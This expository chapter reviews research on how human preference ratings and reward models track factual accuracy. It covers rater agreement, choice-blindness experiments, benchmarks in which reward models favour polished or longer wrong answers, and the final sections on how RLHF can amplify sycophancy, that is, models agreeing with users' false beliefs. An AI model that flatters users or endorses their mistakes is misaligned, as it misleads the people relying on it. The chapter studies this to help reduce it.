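A Bradley-Terry score is meaningful only relative to other scores. Adding 100 to the scores of both Great Wall answers leaves the gap at 1 and every prediction unchanged. The training data only compare answers to the same question, so the loss would also stay the same if each question's scores shifted by a different amount. If a poem about a goldfish scores 2.1 and an answer about tax scores −0.7, the poem isn't necessarily the better answer. The same network produces both scores, so they may be roughly comparable, but the loss doesn't require them to be.

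For the same reason, a score of zero isn't a boundary between good and bad answers. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward scores, for convenience, so that answers written by its contractors averaged 0. A model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings does have a natural midpoint, where it predicts that a like and a dislike are equally probable. But Hong and colleagues trained theirs on nearly equal numbers of each, so its midpoint doesn't correspond to a 50% chance of a like in ordinary use.

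Developers can make a raw score easier to interpret by comparing it with the scores of other answers to the same question. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) converts the raw score into a win rate against answers the model gave before RLHF. If an answer scores higher than 80 out of 100 such answers, its converted score is 0.8.

Winning 80% of comparisons is different from a factual precision of 0.8, which is the share of an answer's claims that are supported, regardless of any other answer. An answer can win that often even when all 101 answers are false.

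The loss uses a question, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, but has no term for whether either answer is true. Accuracy affects the score only as far as raters notice and reward it. In an invented example, 100 raters compare an accurate answer with one that contains an error. Thirty notice the error and choose the accurate answer. The other 70 judge by style, and 50 of them prefer the flawed answer. The vote ties 50–50, so the reward model learns to score the answers equally. If only ten raters had noticed the error and the rest had split in the same proportion, the flawed answer would have won by about 64 to 36 and scored about 0.6 higher.

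*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) distinguishes two faults that can make a reward favour wrong answers. If the reward is supposed to track correctness, as a proof checker does, someone has specified it badly. A reward fitted to human choices can favour wrong answers because the raters did, in which case the fitting has worked as intended and the fault is in the data.

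Raters seem to reward accuracy to some extent. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) scored about 5,000 pairs of long answers on nine qualities and tested which qualities predicted the preferred answer. Coherence and completeness had the most influence. Factuality had a moderate influence, similar to conciseness and the use of examples.

This evidence is rough. About 70% of the pairs came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, with votes on people's comments used as a substitute for preferences. Jahan and colleagues also measured factuality with VeriScore, whose errors would make accuracy look less influential than it was. Relevance appeared slightly harmful, perhaps because both answers in most pairs were relevant.

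### How reliable the ratings are

Raters choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had supplied no training data agreed 77.3%. *HREF* (2024) reports average agreement of 67.0% among annotators with university degrees who had passed a qualification test, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 types of task.

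Some of this disagreement comes from asking one question about several qualities. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators agreed 69.0% of the time about which answer was more helpful and 66.5% of the time about which was safer. When they gave a single verdict covering both, agreement fell to 61.7%, probably because they also had to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

Agreement rates don't show whether raters disagree because of carelessness or differences in taste. If every pair had one right choice and each rater independently picked it 84% of the time, two raters would agree about 73% of the time. The rate could be the same if every rater reported their own preference without error, but some liked detail and others liked brevity. Agreement also doesn't show that raters are accurate, since two raters who both believe the Great Wall myth will agree about the warm answer.

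Asking the same person twice removes differences between people as a source of disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a label is more reliable when the preference is stronger. The usual training data leave out preference strength.

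Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings don't express a preference at all. In PRISM, a dataset in which people score answers out of 100, they found that one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. The second rater may have had a reason for each score, seeing the answer first as balanced and later as evasive.

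Among 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical items rated by the same person, about 20% had scores that differed by at least 15 points. Inattention could explain some of these differences, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But repeating a question won't reveal whether annotators interpret "helpful" the same way. If one consistently reads it as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive", both will look reliable.

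### The choice-blindness experiments

In choice-blindness experiments, people choose between two things, and the experimenter secretly swaps their choice for the alternative to see whether they notice. Wu (2026) tried this with AI answers in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset published by Anthropic. After half of their choices, they saw one answer, labelled as the one they had selected, and explained why it was better. For four of the 20 pairs, this was the answer they had rejected.

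Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. One participant had chosen an answer linking the name "morning star" to Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, for "specific and accurate information".

It would be easy to conclude that 91% of preferences are empty, but the written explanations don't support that:

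| Explanation after a swap | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Matched the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matched the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they seem to have remembered something about it. Others may have noticed the swap without reporting it. The page also showed only one answer, whereas many annotation tools keep both on screen. The experiment doesn't measure how many labels are wrong, because real annotators' choices aren't secretly swapped. It does show that a plausible written reason is weak evidence of a considered choice, so developers can't rely on annotators' justifications to identify careless ratings.

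Wu ran a similar test on 15 LLM judges by telling each one that it had chosen the other answer. Nine almost always corrected the false claim, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. LLM judges were better than people at keeping track of their choices. But when Wu described the choice correctly and said that the other answer was much better, the typical judge gave way 91% of the time.

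Wu also tested how unreliable labels affect a reward model by swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in part of the training data. With 10% of the labels swapped, a small reward model's accuracy at predicting the preferred answer fell by 0.9 percentage points. With 30% swapped, it fell by 4.5 points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of the labels were swapped, or about 33% for a larger model.

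Accuracy holds up because the random mistakes of careless raters partly cancel out, leaving the majority's preference in place. But mistakes that most raters share don't cancel out, and the usual accuracy test wouldn't reveal them because it uses more ratings of the same kind.

Disagreement between raters also limits that accuracy. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose ratings they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. The first figure is almost the same as the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other. A reward model with 72% accuracy may therefore predict one rater's choice about as well as another rater would. The figure doesn't mean that 72% of the answers it prefers are correct.

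### What ratings measure that a fact-check can't

For some qualities, such as clarity and tone, the rater's reaction is the best evidence. If a reader can't follow an explanation, it is unclear to that reader, even if an expert finds it lucid. Similarly, a letter of condolence has failed if it seems cold to the person sending it, and checking it against a reference document wouldn't change that.

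Hong and colleagues found that excessive length was the most common fault in the disliked answers they examined, and accuracy was the most common merit in the liked ones, though this may only mean that the answers seemed accurate to the user. Small differences in wording also mattered. After a complaint, for example, a direct "You are right. What I said earlier was inaccurate" tended to do better than a formal apology with much the same content.

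Ratings can also show whether an answer suits a purpose only the user knows. Suppose a tenant who plans to move out next month asks for a summary of a lease. One summary covers the rent, deposit, repairs and pets, and mentions the notice period in its last line. Another opens with the notice period and leaves out pets. The lease supports every claim in both. An annotator who sees only the request might well prefer the fuller summary, while the tenant would prefer the second.

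Hong and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of fit affects ratings. Prompting five models to work out what sort of person the user was before predicting the click raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points. Asking the models to reason step by step or showing them examples gave smaller and less consistent gains.

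## How the two scores differ on the same answers

A fact-check can pass or fail an answer, and a user can rate the same answer high or low, so there are four combinations. In this invented example, a user asks how often to water a snake plant, a houseplant that needs very little water.

| | Rated high | Rated low |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "Let the soil dry out between waterings. In most homes that means every two or three weeks. Wet roots rot." | "Rarely. Check the soil." |
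| **False** | "Water it every day. Snake plants come from the tropics, and daily watering keeps the leaves firm and glossy." | "Water it every day, and always let the soil dry out completely first." |

The first true answer gives a reason and is easy to act on. "Rarely. Check the soil" is just as correct, but it gives the user little guidance and sounds impatient. True answers can also get low ratings when they hedge, admit ignorance or contradict something the user believes. The first false answer gets a high rating because the user can't see that it is wrong, and it has the same confident tone and tidy explanation as the good answer. Even someone who knows nothing about plants can see the mistake in the other false answer, since soil watered every day never dries out.

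The two scores may agree by coincidence. Users may rate a true answer highly only because it is well explained, in which case they would rate a false answer just as highly if it were explained equally well. Counting how often the scores agree therefore doesn't show how much users respond to the truth. The more informative studies change whether an answer is true while keeping its style the same, or the reverse.

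### Errors that raters don't notice

In the largest of these experiments, errors that nobody had pointed out barely affected ratings. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults who use AI at least monthly a screenshot of one chatbot answer each. The answer was about snake plants, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and it was either right or wrong. The wrong answers contained clear errors. One recommended daily watering and direct sunlight, one multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and one gave a starting dose five times too high. Participants had to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds before rating the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

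Users rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63. The difference is statistically reliable because the sample is large, but it is tiny. If one person rated a right answer and another rated a wrong one, the right answer would get the higher rating only about 55% of the time, by a rough calculation from the reported effect size.

Many participants also saw a cue that showed the chatbot's confidence as high or low. The researchers assigned the cue regardless of whether the answer was right. In this group, ratings averaged 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. They also averaged 3.77 for answers with a high-confidence cue and 3.62 for those with a low-confidence cue, so the cue affected ratings about as much as correctness did.

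Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was right. Trust in the right and wrong answers had differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations before this and differed by 1.9 afterwards, so participants cared about accuracy but hadn't been able to tell which answers were right.

The study used only three topics, with one wrong answer for each, and participants judged replies to somebody else's question. A person asking about their own medicine might look up the dose, but we can't assume they would. In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users by the same team, only 14 said they always checked the answers they got, and 39 said they never did.

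In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had paid crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by AI models of the time. A second group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

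Jahan and colleagues found a similar result in their more recent analysis of long answers. Factuality had a weight of only 0.05 in predicting people's choices, compared with 0.59 for coherence and 0.41 for completeness.

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether tone affects how many errors people notice. They gave the models hidden instructions to write in a particular manner, such as authoritatively or cautiously, collected 1,500 new texts, and carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than these checks found, and they missed more in the assertive texts than in the cautious ones. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the careful checks found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they had less content that could be wrong.

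Raters asked directly about facts were still influenced by other qualities. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues placed some texts under the wrong request, so that a summary of one article might appear beneath a different article. The instructions said to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, yet the crowdworkers reported more factual errors in these misplaced texts. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first, which then affects how they judge each kind of error.

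Across the texts, assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. Better texts may also sound more confident, so this doesn't show that a confident tone caused the high scores. The comparison with the careful checks is better evidence, although the researchers did the checking themselves and the models were much weaker than today's.

### Choosing an answer known to be false

Some people choose a false answer even when they know it is false. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, pairs of ChatGPT answers about events too recent for ChatGPT to have information about. One answer included a warning that ChatGPT might not have the information, and the other gave false information. The instructions explained this, so participants could work out which answer was false.

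In the first version of the experiment, 71 people preferred the falsehood in 247 of 355 choices (70%). In the second, 80 people made the same kind of choice and then had to say whether a sentence in their chosen answer was true. If they got it wrong, they had to wait 30 seconds before trying again. They still preferred the falsehood in 273 of 400 choices (68%). After choosing the falsehood, they answered the true-or-false question correctly 85% of the time, so most of them seem to have understood what they had picked.

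Two further experiments compared an ordinary answer with a version that marked true statements in bold and crossed out false ones. Participants preferred the unmarked version in 60% of 370 choices, and some commented that it looked neater. When other participants had to judge a sentence afterwards, they preferred the unmarked version in only 51% of 375 choices. People seem to have tolerated the untidy markings when they were useful.

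These results are easy to overstate. The workers earned 50 cents for about three minutes of work and had no use for the answers. The 400 choices came from only 80 people, who made five each. More importantly, neither option contained the information requested. The workers chose between a falsehood and an admission of ignorance, and people might well choose differently if one answer were both true and informative.

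When Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues asked directly, participants rated accurate answers as more important than confident but inaccurate ones, and some commented that they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted ignorance. But their choices in the experiment favored falsehoods, so a reward model trained on those choices would learn to score falsehoods higher.

People may also prefer true information in a form that does little to help them. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge whether 40 claims were true. Before giving a final answer, participants could ask for advice, which the researchers had written in eight styles. One style stated the relevant evidence directly and another explained it step by step. Others asked questions, left out a key detail, or added distracting facts. Average accuracy rose from 56% before the advice to 72% after it.

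Participants liked the distracting style best. One said that it gave facts and context quickly and simply. Their accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points with this style, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. Direct evidence and step-by-step explanation both produced significant gains, but participants ranked them in the middle. Participants' confidence rose with every style, including the ones that didn't clearly improve their judgement.

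Sabouri and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. Each style was tested on a different set of five claims, so a style may have done well or badly because of its claims. The paper is also inconsistent about which style helped most, naming the step-by-step explanation in one place and direct evidence in another. The results suggest only that the most popular style wasn't clearly the most useful.

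### Whether reward models can pick out the accurate answer

Reward models learn from human choices, so they could easily inherit this weak response to accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 475 questions from real conversations with AI models. Each question has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. A reward model passes if it scores the accurate answer highest, so random scoring would pass 25% of the time.

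To build the test, the researchers had several language models answer each question both normally and with a hidden instruction to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labelled each answer as accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer from each set of four, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30% of sets on which it disagreed with GPT-4o. They also spot-checked examples. But the labels come mainly from two language models agreeing without reference answers, so they could be wrong where both models share a misconception.

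Reward models did worse when all the inaccurate answers in a set were natural mistakes, made by models trying to answer correctly, than when the mistakes were planted. This may be partly because natural mistakes are more likely to sound right. One planted mistake in the paper, a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes in cricket, sounds odd even to someone who doesn't follow the game. Reward models may also share the gaps in knowledge of the language models they are built on. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on.

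The final test mixes natural and planted errors, because using only natural ones would have left too few questions. It is therefore probably easier than spotting the mistakes that assistants make in ordinary use. These are some of the 2025 results, in percent, with scores on the benchmark's maths questions for comparison:

| Model | Type | Factuality | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5 72B) | LLM judge | 87.2 | 72.7 |
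| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Reward model | 84.6 | 77.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 82.7 | 74.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 75.5 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLM judge | 67.4 | 85.2 |

All five models did far better than chance, so the scores contain some information about accuracy. But even the best model failed to pick the accurate answer about one time in eight. These results may not hold for today's models, which are considerably stronger.

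Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two sets of preferences and found that one set was better for factuality, while the other was better for safety and for staying on topic. A reward model can therefore have a good average score on a benchmark and still be weak on factuality.

### When the wrong answer is more polished

RM-Bench, another test of reward models, separates correctness from presentation. According to *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), each item starts with a right and a wrong answer, both detailed and formatted with features such as headings and lists. A language model rewrites each one in two plainer styles, one detailed but unformatted and the other short. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. The right answer is more polished in three of them, the wrong answer is more polished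 in another three, and the two are equally polished in the rest.

Wang and colleagues tested a reward model they built from Google's Gemma 2 9B and trained on a widely used preference dataset. The first row of the table shows how often it gave the right answer the higher score. Random scoring would do so 50% of the time.

| Training data | Right answer more polished | Equally polished | Wrong answer more polished |
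|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Reweighted | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

The original model's accuracy differed by 45 points depending only on which answer was better presented. When the wrong answer was more polished, the model's accuracy was below chance.

The bias toward longer answers begins in the preference data. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people or models chose the longer answer in 56–63% of pairs across several public datasets, and that reward models trained this mild preference into a strong link between length and score. Preferring the longer answer isn't always a mistake, since it may contain more of what the user needs. But it is a mistake in a third of RM-Bench's comparisons, where the longer answer is wrong.

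To reduce the bias, the researchers estimated how each training pair affected the model's performance on the easy and hard comparisons. They then gave more weight to pairs that would help with the hard ones, even if they hurt performance on the easy ones. The retrained model, shown in the second row, gained 14 points on comparisons where the wrong answer was more polished and lost 14 points on those where the right answer was more polished.

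Accuracy hardly changed on pairs of equally polished answers, which best show whether the model can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. It still failed on about three of these pairs in ten. Reweighting reduced the influence of presentation but added no knowledge to the model. The researchers used RM-Bench results to choose the weights, so some of the improvement may be specific to that test. On RewardBench 2, which they hadn't used to choose the weights, overall accuracy fell slightly, from 77.4% to 76.0%.

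LLM judges can also favour longer answers. In Jahan and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's choice differed from the human one in 419 pairs. In 248 of these it chose the longer answer where people had preferred the shorter, and in 171 it did the reverse. This preference could affect reward models too, because some developers train them on LLM judges' choices. One dataset that Malik and colleagues used consists of 270,000 choices by GPT-4o.

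More recently, in *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to list the differences between two answers before choosing one. The judge labels each difference as material, such as a factual error, or immaterial, such as decorative formatting, and bases its criteria only on the material ones. The larger version scored 76.1% on RM-Bench overall and 73.1% on its chat questions, the best results in their comparison. But the comparison leaves out the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, whose developers used 26 million carefully selected preference pairs to make them resistant to length and formatting. RM-Bench covers maths, code and safety as well as chat, so its overall score doesn't purely measure factual judgement.

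### Errors buried in long answers

A reward model may also miss an error because of where it appears in an answer. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) took 100 requests and had a language model write answers of eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (very roughly 750 to 6,000 words). They made two copies of each answer, then inserted one or more false statements into one copy and similar but true statements at the same places in the other. Longer answers received more insertions. The two copies had the same length and style, so a reward model could prefer the right one only by detecting an error.

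The researchers tested this on GPT-4o, used as an LLM judge, and on a conventional reward model. GPT-4o generally did worse as the answers got longer, and it missed more errors in the middle than at the beginning or end. The conventional reward model was less affected by length, but it was best at catching errors near the end. A mistake in the middle of a long report is therefore less likely to lower the report's score than the same mistake in the last paragraph.

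This part of the study covered only two models, both from 2024, and used planted errors, which are probably easier to catch than natural ones. The paper's main benchmark is less informative about factual accuracy. It tests whether reward models pick the best of several long answers, but except in maths, the "best" answer is the one that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred. The preferred answers were also longer on average. The top reward model scored 74.9%, which for most questions measures agreement with those two judges.

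### Correlations across models

Malik and colleagues found that reward models that predict human choices well also tend to be better at recognising right answers, which suggests that the two scores do not measure entirely different things. They compared 17 reward models on two tests from a benchmark called PPE. One test measures how often a reward model agrees with people's votes on Chatbot Arena. The other measures how often it prefers correct answers over incorrect ones in maths, programming, science, general knowledge and following instructions. The correlation between the models' scores on the two tests was 0.93.

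The 0.93 correlation depends heavily on three reward models that the researchers deliberately trained badly, by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the data. One of them scored 36% on human votes and 40% on correctness, far below the rest. Leaving out all three lowers the correlation to about 0.63, based on the scores published for each model. This lower figure is quite uncertain because the other 14 models all scored between 59.5% and 63.5% on human votes. But the 0.93 mostly shows that a badly trained reward model does poorly on both tests.

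One of the three badly trained models agreed with human votes 62.2% of the time, about as often as the good models, but preferred the correct answer only 54.5% of the time, less often than any of them. A developer who looked only at its agreement with votes wouldn't have noticed anything wrong.

In a larger comparison, Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests. Models with higher RewardBench 2 scores picked better answers, with a correlation of 0.87, and the factuality part of the benchmark was the best predictor. A reward model that can identify an accurate answer therefore tends to be useful for other tasks.

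All these correlations are between scores for reward models, so they don't show whether assistants that win more votes from users also make fewer factual errors. Testing that would require vote rankings and fact-check scores for the same assistants, preferably without a few very weak ones that could dominate the result.

### When the two scores agree

User ratings are most likely to agree with a fact-check when the rater can see the consequence of a mistake. Someone who runs a program and gets an error message can press thumbs-down without understanding the fault. But a user who rates the program before running it has seen only tidy code and a confident explanation. And if the program runs but adds up the figures wrongly, the user may never find out.

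In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers agreed more about whether a text was a refusal (0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether it contained factual errors (0.64). Anyone can recognize a refusal by reading the text, but finding a factual error requires knowledge or a search.

LLM judges have an advantage when they can work out the answer themselves. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right answer to 89.8% of maths questions but only 75.5% of factual ones. It can redo a calculation, but without a search tool it can't find a date it hasn't learned. Conventional reward models, which score answers without writing out reasoning, don't have this advantage. In Huang and colleagues' tests on long maths solutions, most of them were right only about 70% of the time, while the best LLM judge was right 90% of the time.

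Raters who know the topic should also be better at spotting wrong answers. A keen gardener would reject the advice to water a snake plant every day, however well the assistant put it. But people who can check an answer don't always do so. The physics problem in Warren and colleagues' experiment needed only a school formula and one division. Among participants who saw a confidence cue, the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers was not detectably larger for physics than for the drug dose. Some participants surely spotted the mistake, but too few to change the average rating much.

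### Whether better raters would close the gap

If people miss errors because they lack knowledge or time, developers could hire experts or pay raters to take longer. Warren and colleagues' experiment partly supports this, since ratings followed the truth closely once people knew it. But this is the best possible case, because the researchers told participants whether the answer was right and reminded them when asking for a new rating, while a real expert would have to find the error first.

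Experts sometimes miss errors even in their own fields. The specialists who labelled sentences for the DeepFact benchmark got only 61% of its hidden tests right, though most of these contained planted errors. None of the rating experiments in this section compared lower-paid raters with better-paid ones, so they don't show the effect of higher pay alone. Hosking and colleagues expect precise instructions, plenty of examples and knowledgeable annotators to reduce the problem but not remove it.

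People can still prefer an answer when they know it contains an error. Participants in experiments by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues had been told about the falsehoods and still chose them about two thirds of the time. Education made no significant difference in three of the four experiments. In the fourth, people with bachelor's degrees chose the falsehood 76% of the time, while the most and least educated groups rarely did. But those two groups made only 54 choices in total, which came from about 11 people making five choices each.

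The two studies' results are compatible because the participants had different tasks. Warren and colleagues' participants rated one answer on its own, and marked it down sharply when they learned it was wrong. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues' participants had to choose between a wrong answer and no answer. Someone could have a low opinion of both and still pick the wrong answer because it at least looks like a reply.

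Developers can tell annotators to put accuracy first, give them time to look things up and reject any answer with a factual error. This would probably bring the two scores much closer together, but mainly because the annotators would be fact-checking, with the same demands on time and money and the same dependence on good evidence. It wouldn't change thumbs-up ratings from ordinary users, who don't follow guidelines and often asked the question because they didn't know the answer.

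## What happens when models are trained on ratings

Training on ratings can make a model give wrong answers more often than it did before, even if raters only slightly prefer agreeable wrong answers.

### How training enlarges a small preference

Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens. Take a question in which the user states a mistaken belief, so that each possible answer either corrects the user or agrees with the mistake. RLHF pushes the model towards answers with high rewards, while a penalty holds it near its starting point. With the best possible trade-off between the two, the probability of an answer y after training is:

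new probability = old probability × e^(β × r(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward model's score for answer y, and β is the strength of the optimization, which is higher when the penalty is weaker. Dividing by Z, the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In an invented example, 60% of the starting model's answers are correct and have a reward of 1.0. The other 40% agree with the user's mistake and have a reward of 1.5. At β = 1, the calculation is:

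correct answers: 0.6 × e^1.0 ≈ 1.63

wrong answers: 0.4 × e^1.5 ≈ 1.79

share of wrong answers: 1.79 / (1.63 + 1.79) ≈ 52%

At β = 2, the two weights are 4.43 and 8.03, so 64% of the answers are wrong. At β = 5, 89% are wrong. Raters don't need a strong bias to cause this, since under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.5 means they choose the agreeing answer about 62% of the time.

The general result covers any behaviour g, such as endorsing a false belief:

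change in how often g occurs = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is over the starting model's answers. Since Z is always positive, training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour correlates positively with the exponentiated reward in those answers. In the example at β = 1, the covariance is 0.42 and Z is 3.42, so the behaviour's rate rises by 0.42/3.42, or about 12 points, from 40% to 52%.

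The size of the change depends on how uncertain the model was initially. If only 1% of its answers had agreed with the user, the same rewards would have raised that share to 1.6% at β = 1 and 2.7% at β = 2.

The exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores, so the type of answer with the higher average reward can still become less common. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually clear, scores 5. Agreeing answers have the higher average (1 against 0.5), and weak optimization with β = 0.1 makes agreement more common. At β = 0.5, the few high-scoring corrections get enough weight to make agreement less common.

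Developers can get a similar effect without training by having a model write several answers and showing the user the one with the highest reward. In the first example, any agreeing answer gets a higher reward than any correct one, so the user sees a correct answer only if all the candidates are correct. The chance of that is 60% with one candidate, 36% with two and 13% with four.

The reward gap comes from ratings of pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. It depends on the average log-odds across these pairs, so the type of answer that wins more often can still have the lower average reward. If raters favour the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten but reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth, agreeing answers win 54% of the time overall but have a lower average reward than correcting ones.

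Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that the second cause is stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. If so, training on users' ratings would produce more sycophancy than training on ratings from independent annotators.

### How often reward models favour agreement

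Shapira and colleagues measured how common the reward gap is. They took questions from standard tests, including TruthfulQA, and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenged a right answer the assistant had already given. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's stance and 64 when told to be accurate. Three open reward models then scored the answers.

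On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The researchers then had a different model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers per prompt grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward and rarer on the others, as the theory predicts. A model also agreed with users' mistakes more often after RLHF than before.

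The 30–40% figure is rough. The reward models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they may also have differed in warmth, confidence or length, and the reward models may have responded to those differences. Some prompts also had nothing to correct, such as one in which the user suggests that the assistant's favourite colour is blue.

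Other reward models vary far more. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often five of them switched from a right answer to a wrong one that the user had suggested. The rate ranged from 25% to 87% on multiple-choice arithmetic questions and from 12% to 58% on PlausibleQA, another question set. The best model on one set wasn't the best on the other, so a developer can't assume that a reward model will resist users' mistakes on one kind of question because it resists them on another.

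A developer could correct the reward directly. In the example with rewards of 1.0 and 1.5, subtracting 0.5 from every answer that endorses the mistake would keep wrong answers at 40%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right penalty of this kind prevents any increase in sycophancy while otherwise changing the trained model as little as possible, though they haven't tried it in practice. The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so someone has to fact-check that belief first.

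### Agreement in the preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this bias in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. It correctly predicted the choice in 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

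Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a win, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Answers that GPT-4 judged truthful also won more often, other things being equal. Agreeing with the user conflicts with being truthful only when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts based on 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

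To make the test severe, the researchers generated 4,096 answers agreeing with each misconception and used a reward model to pick the most appealing one. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to other people's questions.

When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to praise work that the user liked.

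*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a more recent analysis of HH-RLHF and two other preference datasets, suggests the bias is less consistent. Preferred answers validated the user slightly more on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A rater who rewards an assistant for agreeing with a correct statement isn't rewarding sycophancy, so a count of agreeable answers will overstate the problem if it ignores whether the user was right.

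### Whether sycophancy starts with preference training

Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Don't Blame The Preferences* with three open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The stage just before preference training is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

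The table shows three kinds of sycophancy, in percent, before and after preference training. The first is abandoning a correct answer under pressure from the user. The second is siding with the user's opinions, for which 50% would be neutral. The third combines several habits in personal advice, such as validating the user's feelings and accepting their account without question.

| Model | Abandons correct answer | Sides with opinion | Personal advice |
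|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4 → 48.0 | 91.8 → 91.8 | 76.6 → 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5 → 63.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 83.9 → 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9 → 45.1 | 84.8 → 92.0 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was only about 0.3 points. The largest later increase came during a final stage of training that used automatically checkable rewards instead of preferences, when OLMo's score for siding with opinions rose by another 11.7 points, to 93.5%.

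These results are consistent with Shapira and colleagues' theorem, which describes how much training changes a behaviour and in which direction. The theorem allows for a model that was highly sycophantic at the start, and for sycophancy to decrease when the reward favours corrections. But the results count against the common assumption that human ratings are the main source of sycophancy.

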